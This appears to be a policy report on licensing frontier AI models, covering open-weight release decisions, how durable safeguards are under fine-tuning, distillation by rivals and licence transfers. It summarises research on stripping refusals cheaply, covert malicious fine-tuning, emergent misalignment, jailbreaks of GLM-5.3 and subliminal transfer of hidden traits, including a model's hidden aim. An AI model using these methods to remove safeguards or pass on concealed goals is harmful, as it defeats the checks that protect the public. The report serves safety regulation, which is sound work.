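| Decide after tests that catch 80% of dangerous models | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 8.1 − 4 | 4.1 |
| Decide after tests that catch 50% | 8.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 8.1 − 10 | −1.9 |

An authority that had to decide before training would require the developer to withhold the weights. Waiting for test results before deciding is better if the tests catch more than about 60% of dangerous models. If pressure on the testers cuts their detection rate to 50%, committing early to withhold the weights is better.

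The loss in the last row depends on the authority trusting its tests too much. Publication is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 4.8%. That chance is 2.4% for a model that passes the better tests and 5.8% for one that passes the weaker tests. An authority that knew how weak its tests had become would therefore refuse to let any model be published, for a payoff of zero. A promise made before training protects against an authority that doesn't know this, or that knows it and gives in to pressure. But if the authority only fears such pressure, waiting to decide is better unless the chance of it exceeds about 68%.

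By the same arithmetic, timing matters less for a hosted service. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous hosted model after it had done a tenth of the harm, launching it untested would yield 9 − 2 = 7, and testing it first would yield 8.1 − 0.4 = 7.7. Testing first therefore adds 0.7 for a hosted service, compared with 4.1 for publication.

The hosted service would keep earning money without publication, so pressure to publish is more likely to come from rivals who have already published, or from customers who were promised the weights, than from the need to recover the money spent on training.

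### Testing the model an attacker would build

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of the model it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff and at least $1 million of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They first trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and in cyberattack, using 264 practice hacking challenges.

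The biology version beat o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time, by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The cyber version scored below o3 throughout, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

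OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level of danger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisers reached the same conclusion about the retrained gpt-oss, and that on most biology tests some other open model already scored about as well as it did. OpenAI then published the gpt-oss weights.

This is good evidence of what a well-funded attacker could have done in August 2025, but weaker evidence about later years. Wallace and colleagues concede that they used small training sets and simple tools, but no forecast could have replaced their study.

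Few developers do this. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, has since reported one for its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and versions that the company trained to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with biological, chemical or cyber tasks compared with existing open models.

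A standard based on the models already published can drift. If each release may be 5% more capable than the best model already public, the tenth could be 63% more capable than the best model at the start. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend also judging a model's absolute danger. An authority could do so by comparing the model in every application with a fixed baseline.

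*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for published models than for hosted ones. It would allow full publication only if the risks remained acceptable even after others had removed the model's safeguards or trained it to do harm. If the risks were tolerable only with safeguards in place, the developer would restrict access or release the model in stages. If they were unacceptable, the developer would suspend the release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes some of the most capable open models.

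### How long safeguards last in other people's hands

The authority could worry much less about a published model if it kept refusing dangerous requests however people modified it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It applied nine kinds of modification, using 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings of each, and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). It counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%, since a broken model is not much use to an attacker.

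Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after its worst modification, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. An authority should therefore seek durability results from someone other than the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists the real-world effectiveness of these techniques as a key gap in the evidence.

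A licence condition requiring the published model to refuse dangerous requests would stop some careless or casual misuse. But the authority should largely disregard it when estimating what a determined person could do.

### What the developer has to do before training

Removing a model's trained refusals is easier than teaching it biology it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Even the more elaborate two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation.

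The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it. The safeguards that the team had added after the original training failed after less than a tenth as much of this training.

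That is the most encouraging result in this field, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with ten thousand times that budget. The questions also tested knowledge rather than the ability to make anything, and the filtered models could answer them when given a document containing the information. Adding a further safeguard prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood documents combined with retraining.

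OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well on biology as its general ability would have predicted. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filter matter, and that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of knowledge. They are less sure that it works for abilities closely tied to useful ones. Cyberattack is the obvious example, because a developer would struggle to sell a programming model that doesn't understand software flaws.

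Filtering has to come before the run, so the developer must declare at the outset that it hopes to publish. Filtering also makes a late decision safer. Suppose it halves the chance of danger, from 10% to 5%. Publishing untested would still lose 0.5 on average. Waiting for the 80% tests would yield 8.55 − 2 = 6.55, and even if pressure lowered detection to 50%, the result would be 8.55 − 5 = 3.55. With an unfiltered model, the same drop in detection turned a gain into a loss.

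### GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai itself chose to put off a decision on publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3. It presented the model on 14 August but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that Z.ai wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It published the weights on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Z.ai's own scores on ExploitBench, a test of attack skills, as 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 24.4 for its predecessor. If Z.ai had promised before training to publish the weights, it would have based that promise on something like the lower score.

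Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Z.ai, present the episode as an example of careful release. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then widened access, and it published the weights last, after completing its safety evaluations.

Outside assessments were less favourable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of them worked on the protected versions of Anthropic's Claude. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But CAISI, the US government's testing office, had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Both assessments appeared too late to influence the decision, CAISI's on 17 September and Anthropic's on 29 September.

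Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use the model too, so it isn't clear that publishing it did more harm than good. But a two-week pause with the developer deciding alone is, as a procedure, probably closer to the 50% test than to the 80% test.

### For and against open weights

One argument for publishing the weights is that it increases competition. A small company can build a product on a published model without spending billions to train its own, and prices fall when customers can choose between many companies that host it. Publication also lets an organisation with sensitive records run the model on its own machines, and lets people adapt it to languages that large developers neglect.

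Publishing the weights also helps researchers, since some work on how models function needs direct access to them. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose publication let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

Published models also free customers from depending on a supplier, which has mattered more to them since the US government forced two hosted models offline in June 2026.

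Some of these benefits don't require publication. A developer could give vetted researchers supervised access to the weights, and could let small companies train a hosted model on their own data. Independence is much harder to provide without publication, because whoever hosts a model can stop hosting it. Publication removes that risk for a hospital that relies on the model, but it also means that no one can cut off a criminal who uses it.

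There are already signs of criminal use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### The American exclusion

MacCarthy attributes the reported exclusion of open-weight models from the American review partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. He agrees with them that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the exclusion goes too far. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no sense in exempting that model from the tests its hosted predecessor would face.

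One objection to MacCarthy is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people will remove them. He replies that people can defeat the safeguards on hosted models too. That is true but a weak reply, because a host can at least notice and close the account. A better answer is that the review should test what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Removing the safeguards later would then not invalidate the review's findings.

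The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban because anyone can copy the file. MacCarthy points out that most people get models from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law applies to all these companies. The size of the best models supports his argument. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, so few people could run it at home.

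However, a ban on a published model would mainly affect law-abiding companies. They would stop using it, so the benefit of 10 would largely disappear. A state's hackers or a rich criminal group would keep their copies, so most of the harm of 200 would remain. Refusing publication in the first place would prevent both the benefit and the harm. This is a strong reason to hold the review earlier, but only a weak reason to exempt open models from it.

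The exclusion also rewards the riskier choice, since a company can avoid the review and any restricted launch by publishing its model.

An earlier American policy fits the evidence better. In 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option to act later. It observed that restrictions work best before an ability first appears in a published model, and therefore proposed watching the most capable hosted models for early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do.

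That warning is now short. Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. An authority that started writing its rules when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April would have had less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

### Chinese models and the House report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

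The House Homeland Security Committee compares this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. It expects models to be harder to trace than that equipment, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. It also warns that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

The chairmen don't conclude that companies should stop publishing weights. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The investigators asked whether American companies had any choice besides expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese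 AI Models*, 2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

More American open models would reduce dependence on China, but a criminal can retrain an American model to remove its safeguards just as cheaply as a Chinese one. The dependence is also more limited than the comparison with Huawei suggests, because Beijing can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. It could still withhold the next version, and the House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

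The pressure in the example would most likely come from this competition. Whenever an authority refused an American developer, it would face the complaint that customers will use a Chinese model instead. The complaint is a strong one when an equally dangerous model is already public. If the applicant's model would be the first public model that dangerous, the complaint shows only that refusal would lose the developer customers.

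### Staged release

Staged release makes waiting less costly, because people can use the model while the authority gathers evidence. Thinking Machines proposes starting with selected defenders, who could find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Vetted defenders would then get fine-tuning access, vetted safety researchers would get access to the model's internals, and the public would get a monitored service. Publication might follow, but the company stresses that the stages need not end there. (It sells fine-tuning access, so it has a commercial interest in one of them.)

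Thinking Machines' own practice was a little less open-ended. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company published Inkling's weights at launch and announced that Inkling-Small's would follow after testing. Announcing a release before testing is finished makes it harder for a company to act on bad test results.

Hosted use is worth quite a long delay if it improves the decision. Suppose a year of records from customers and researchers raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%. If publication lost none of its benefit in that year, the average result would rise from 4.1 to 6.1 (8.1 − 2). The wait would be worthwhile unless publication lost more than about a quarter of its benefit. Newer models appear quickly enough that this could happen within a year, so the authority shouldn't make every developer wait that long.

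Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want openness to depend on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure.

The training approval for the $5 billion application should forbid the developer from publishing the weights without a separate release approval, and should require it to filter the most dangerous biology from the training data. The authority should set the main tests and pass marks at the same time, before anyone is waiting for the weights, but keep the right to add tests for abilities nobody foresaw. When the developer applies for release, outside testers would retrain the model as a well-funded attacker might. If they ran out of time or couldn't agree on the result, the weights would stay private.

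## Whether licence conditions survive fine-tuning and distillation

Even if the authority never lets the developer of the $5 billion model publish the weights, other people can acquire some of the model's abilities. A rival can train a different model on replies from the hosted service, and the licence doesn't bind the rival. Customers with fine-tuning access can have the developer alter the model for them. The licence still binds the developer, but the authority has never tested the altered versions.

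### How distillation works

The rival starts with a weaker model, either its own or a published one. It sends many prompts to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the replies, and discards the bad ones, such as those containing code that fails when run. It then trains the weaker model (the student) to produce the remaining replies, using the same next-token method as in an initial training run. The rival doesn't need access to the teacher's weights.

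How much the student learns depends on what the service reveals. If the reply to an algebra problem is just "42", the student sees the result but not how to reach it. A reasoning trace, the model's written working, gives it the steps to imitate. (A computer program contains most of its own working, so the answer alone teaches a lot.)

Output probabilities carry even more information. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" a probability of 60% as the next word, "grows" 30% and "falls" 1%. If the student is trained only on the teacher's answer, its training reduces −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the word the teacher produced. If it is trained on the probabilities, it also learns that either of the first two words would do and that the third is almost certainly wrong. This training reduces −Σ *q* ln *p*, summed over every possible token, where *q* is the teacher's probability for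 each token and *p* is the student's. A developer distilling its own model can use these probabilities freely, but an outsider gets them only if the service provides them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists detailed replies, reasoning traces and token probabilities among the outputs that let a competitor copy a model's abilities.

Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. It works just as well without permission from the original model's developer, which creates a difficulty for a licence.

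### What a compute threshold misses

Suppose the law requires a licence for runs above 10²⁶ operations. The rival downloads a published model with 100 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. It then buys 150 million replies of 2,000 tokens each from the hosted service, 3 × 10¹¹ tokens in all, and trains the downloaded model on them once. At six operations per parameter per token, and the rental price used earlier, the figures are:

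| Step | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The licensed run | about 9 × 10²⁷ | $5 billion |
| Initial training of the published model | 6 × 10²⁴ | Nothing to the rival |
| Training that model on the replies | 1.8 × 10²³ | About $100,000 |

The replies would cost another $15 million at $50 per million output tokens, the price that Fortune (2026) gives for Anthropic's Fable. The rival would therefore spend about 0.3% of what the licensed developer spent. Its model would have used about 6% of the operations that trigger a licence, and would still fall below a threshold lowered to 10²⁵. The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would prohibit this training because it bans further training above 10²³ operations, but a rival that bought half as many replies would stay under that limit.

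### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million distillation exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, reported much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges counted in February | Exchanges counted in September |
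|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | — |
| Z.ai | — | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | — | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, Tom's Hardware reported. The two counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

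The exchange totals measure the size of the operations better than the amount of ability transferred, because an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies as if their own models had written them, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

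OpenAI made similar accusations in a February memo to the House Select Committee on China. It wrote that it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees hiding their origin behind third-party routers, according to passages quoted by The News. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, in a joint advisory that describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

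DeepSeek did not immediately answer reporters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about Anthropic's September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce, however, dismissed the American claims as lacking evidence in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It also pointed to how soon Chinese models appear after American ones and said that many American companies distil Chinese models. China's foreign ministry later called the agencies' accusations smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

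The point about timing is weak. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so distillation is possible even when releases are close together. The ministry's point about American practice is stronger. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling. However, Moonshot publishes that model's weights, and nobody needed false accounts to use it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its account records. But the American agencies reached much the same conclusion, and it seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place.

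The American response has so far been mostly advice. A White House memo in April told federal departments to share intelligence with developers, but it was a policy statement with no binding force and no sanctions, as The Next Web noted. A House bill would require the government to assess such attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. By October the government had put no Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, observed. Existing export law offers little help. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former export-control official, told Fortune (2026). (An API is the interface through which customers' software uses a hosted model.)

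### How much ability passes to the student

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) reports an experiment small enough for anyone to repeat. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model answered 10,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter student model trained on the answers. The training would have cost at most about $3 at the rental price above. The student then solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 91.5% of a set of programming problems, compared with 78.4% and 98.8% for the teacher. The student was already capable before this training, so its scores can't be attributed entirely to the teacher.

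When Jiang removed the working and left only final answers, the student's mathematics score fell to 31.4%, below its starting score. Its programming score rose slightly, to 93.9%. Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore protect its mathematical ability much better than its ability to write software, including software for attacks. Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a student from another family might learn less.

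More important for a regulator, Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a student model reach dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattack even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over. If this is right, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't prevent a distilled model from helping someone make a pathogen. Anthropic published no figures for this finding, and the size of the effect matters a great deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distilled models do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

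A student model can also acquire traits that are not visible in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed to the student, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations. But the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

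Follow-up work suggests the effect is real but fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested whether skill at hard science questions could be transferred the same way. The student models' average score rose from 26.25% to between 28% and 29.5% after training on number sequences, and to about 31% after training on ordinary text. Guessing on that four-choice test scores 25%, so the students started with almost none of the skill, and a gain of two or three points is weak evidence of transfer.

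The hidden traits are therefore mostly a concern when a developer distils its own model into a smaller version from the same base. If the large model had a hidden aim, the small one might inherit it through data that looks clean. An authority should want the smaller version itself tested, and not accept a review of the training data instead.

### Fine-tuning access

A customer who fine-tunes a model can change its tone, its skill at a narrow task and its willingness to refuse. Fine-tuning can't remove the filters on requests and replies or the monitoring of accounts, because these are separate from the model's weights and the developer keeps running them.

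Fine-tuning can easily damage a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, well-meant training data weakened refusals somewhat, so a customer can cause this damage by accident. Checking the data doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues used examples that each looked innocent to train GPT-4 to carry out harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code.

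These models are old, and developers have had time to improve their checks, but nothing here suggests that the refusals an authority tested will survive in every variant. It is safer to assume that they won't, and that the outer filters and monitoring have to be good enough without them.

That is a reason to decide on fine-tuning access at deployment approval. Before training, there is no model to fine-tune, and the developer may not have built the filters. Once the model is trained, testers can buy access as a hostile customer would and see what gets past the filters. The training approval should only set the standard the service will have to meet and record that the developer hopes to sell fine-tuning, so that lenders know the income is uncertain.

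The authority can't examine the variants one at a time. Suppose customers create 10,000, of which ten are dangerous, and an automatic test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test flags about 108 variants, of which about 100 belong to innocent customers. These false alarms are tolerable if someone at the company reviews each flagged variant within a day or two, but a serious nuisance if the service suspends every flagged variant for a month.

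### The European rules on modified models

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deal with both problems by counting computation. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties under the AI Act, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. (If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.)

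A third of the computing for the $5 billion model is worth about $1.7 billion. The rule spares small companies paperwork meant for large ones, which is a reasonable aim, but it is almost unrelated to danger, because a few cents' worth of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

The guidelines also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, including data the developer later discards. A distiller would therefore have to add the computation used to generate the teacher's replies to its own total, which closes part of the gap but makes little difference in the earlier example. If the teacher has a trillion parameters and uses two operations per parameter for each token it generates, the replies took 6 × 10²³ operations. The student's total rises from about 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 6.8 × 10²⁴, still below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the rival's work is treated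 as a modification of the published model, it comes to about 13% of the original computation, well short of a third.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. This could cover a distilled model, but only once somebody has noticed how capable it is.

### Remedies and what they cost legitimate users

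**Checking customers.** When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity and ban those who don't. Honest customers lose some privacy, and a few will lose access because they lack the right documents or work in an unsupported country. A determined distiller can get round the check by using a real company's stolen credentials or by buying saved conversations from a reseller, as Anthropic found SenseTime had done. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

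Selling a model only to vetted customers is a much stronger version of the same measure. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the public. But restricting sales leaves everyone else without the model, so it is worth requiring only for the most dangerous models.

**Limiting what the service reveals.** Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace. Customers can still get correct answers, but they find it harder to check how the model reached them. Summaries don't stop distillation. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on summaries from commercial frontier models, and the students still gained some ability. Jiang's cruder method, which removed the working altogether, cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%.

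A service can also alter its replies so that student models trained on them learn less. Allouah and colleagues show that researchers have overrated such defences by testing them against students that give every reply equal weight. When the student gave more weight to the most useful replies, its accuracy against the leading defences rose by roughly half. Another defence seemed to cut a student's score on school mathematics problems from 57.7% to 8.6%, but in the data its inventors released, the typical explanation had shrunk from 240 words to two, which no paying customer would want.

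The three American agencies recommend altering replies only for suspected distillers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes a way to do this that changes the style of the replies and leaves most of the answers correct. Customers whom the developer wrongly suspects then get worse replies and may never learn of it. A licence that permits this should give them some way to complain.

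There is some evidence that these defences work. Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic says Z.ai also gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable, but that its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. A condition in one developer's licence can therefore push distillers towards another developer's models or the same developer's older ones. The authority would have to apply a common standard to every model with the ability it wants to protect.

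The law could require anyone who trains a model on a large volume of another model's replies to disclose that model's name and test the new one. Honest companies would comply at modest cost, but the duty would be tiresome for university groups and start-ups that distil small models every week, so it needs a generous exemption for weak models. Dishonest companies would not disclose the model they had used, and companies abroad could ignore the duty. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, urges the American government to link its policy on distillation to the control of advanced chips. That might slow a company building a model with trillions of parameters, but it would hardly affect the rival in the example, which needs $100,000 worth of computing to train on the replies.

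**Thresholds based on ability.** The most direct remedy is to require approval for any model that scores above a set threshold on tests of dangerous skills, however it was made. A distilled model above the threshold then needs the same deployment or release approval as its teacher. The drawback is that many more developers have to test their models, including those whose models turn out to be harmless. A short automatic screening test would limit the burden for most of them, with the full examination only for models that score near the threshold. This is the best of the four remedies because it doesn't depend on detecting a rival's distillation, but it works only where the authority has power over the developer or the companies that host the model.

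When the authority decides on deployment for the $5 billion application, it should count the harm from likely copies of the model. On the earlier figures (in billions), the hosted service and fine-tuning are worth 18, with an expected harm of 6, and publishing the weights would add an expected harm of 10. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody abroad distils the hosted model into an open one that does 40% as much harm as publication would. That adds 1.2 to the service's expected harm and lowers its net value, after training costs, from 7 to 5.8, so the service is still worth approving. But if the chance were 90% and the copy did nearly as much harm as publication, the extra harm would be about 9 and the net value would fall below zero. The authority should then restrict the service to vetted customers or refuse it.

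## What happens to a licence when the developer or the weights are sold

An authority that approves the $5 billion run is judging the applicant as well as the plan. It needs to know who runs the company, whether the company can protect the weights from theft, and which courts can punish the company for breaking a promise. A sale can change all three in a day, even if the model stays the same.

The table assumes a law that covers training but doesn't mention transfers.

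| Event | Who holds the weights afterwards | Whether the original conditions bind that holder |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys control of the developer | The same company, under a new owner | Yes, but they bind the company and not its owner |
| The developer merges into another company | The combined company | Usually, because it takes over the old company's duties |
| The developer sells the weights | The buyer, and the seller too if it keeps a copy | Only the seller |
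| The developer becomes insolvent | The developer at first, then whoever buys from it | Yes, until a sale |

A licensed developer's new owner can replace the board and cut the security budget, even though the authority has never assessed that owner. A merger can also give thousands of the other company's employees a route to the weights. Selling the weights is worse, because the buyer has never held a licence and may never do a training run that needs one. Insolvency usually leads to a change of owner, a merger or a sale of the weights. An American company that files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 normally keeps running its business under court supervision, but it may struggle to pay its security staff, and its creditors want it to sell assets.

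### Consent to a transfer

Section 184 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Inalienability of licenses*, forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear licence, directly or through a change of control, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. Under eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, the buyer must supply as much information about its identity, skills and finances as a first-time applicant. The Commission approves the transfer if the buyer is qualified and nothing else in the law forbids it. The state authority that took over the Shoreham nuclear plant's licence in 1992 needed this consent.

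Another NRC rule, *Inalienability of licenses*, applies the same test to the right to possess plutonium and enriched uranium. This is a better model for weights than the reactor rule because it covers the dangerous material separately from the plant that made it.

Under the NRC's *Creditor regulations*, a bank can take a mortgage on a reactor without asking permission, but it can't take possession until it has its own licence or the Commission transfers the existing one. The same limit applies to a court-appointed receiver and to anyone who buys the plant at a foreclosure sale.

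The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must also consent before anyone takes over a radio licence or the company that holds it. Its test is whether the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", which allows it to refuse a competent buyer. Such a broad test also gives third parties more grounds to object. When the bankrupt company NextWave wanted to sell licences to Cingular for $1.4 billion, a rival, Nextel, objected that the deal would cost taxpayers more than $700 million. The FCC dismissed the objection and approved the sale (Mark, 2004, *FCC OKs Cingular To Buy NextWave Licenses*). An AI authority would probably do better with the narrower nuclear test, which gives rivals and politicians less to dispute.

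### NextWave's unpaid debts

NextWave went bankrupt because of its licences. It bid about $4.74 billion for 63 of them at auction, payable in instalments, and each licence would be cancelled automatically if NextWave missed a payment. By the time the FCC handed the licences over, they were worth less than $1 billion. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998 and stopped paying its creditors. The FCC declared the licences cancelled and auctioned them again.

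American bankruptcy law forbids a government body to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt holder has not paid a debt that bankruptcy could wipe out. In the US Supreme Court case *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc* (2003), the FCC argued that it had a regulatory motive for revoking NextWave's licences, and that prompt payment was a condition of the licences and not an ordinary debt. Justice Scalia rejected both arguments, writing that the motive was irrelevant and that "a debt is a debt". Justice Breyer dissented because he thought Congress had meant only to stop governments from discriminating against people for being bankrupt.

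The two sides settled in April 2004. The FCC (2004) announced that the government would recover at least $4 billion and that most of the disputed spectrum would become available for other uses. That spectrum had been tied up since 1998. It covered dozens of crowded markets, including New York and Chicago, according to the Associated Press (2004).

The ruling would stop an AI authority from cancelling a bankrupt developer's licence solely over unpaid fees, but it does not stop a regulator from withdrawing a licence for safety reasons. The same section of the law also forbids a government body to revoke a licence solely because the holder is bankrupt or insolvent, so a clause ending the training licence when the developer files for bankruptcy would probably fail too. Congress could write an exception for AI. Scalia pointed out that it had written exceptions for some agricultural laws.

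### The sale of 23andMe

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held DNA data on roughly 15 million people. The company said it refused bids from buyers based in or controlled from countries such as China and Russia. The Justice Department reminded the court in a filing that federal rules already restricted such sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says 23andMe Deal Could Prompt National Security Review* (2025). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned that any buyer would have to follow 23andMe's existing privacy policy, according to The Record's *FTC says 23andMe purchaser must uphold existing privacy policy for data handling*.

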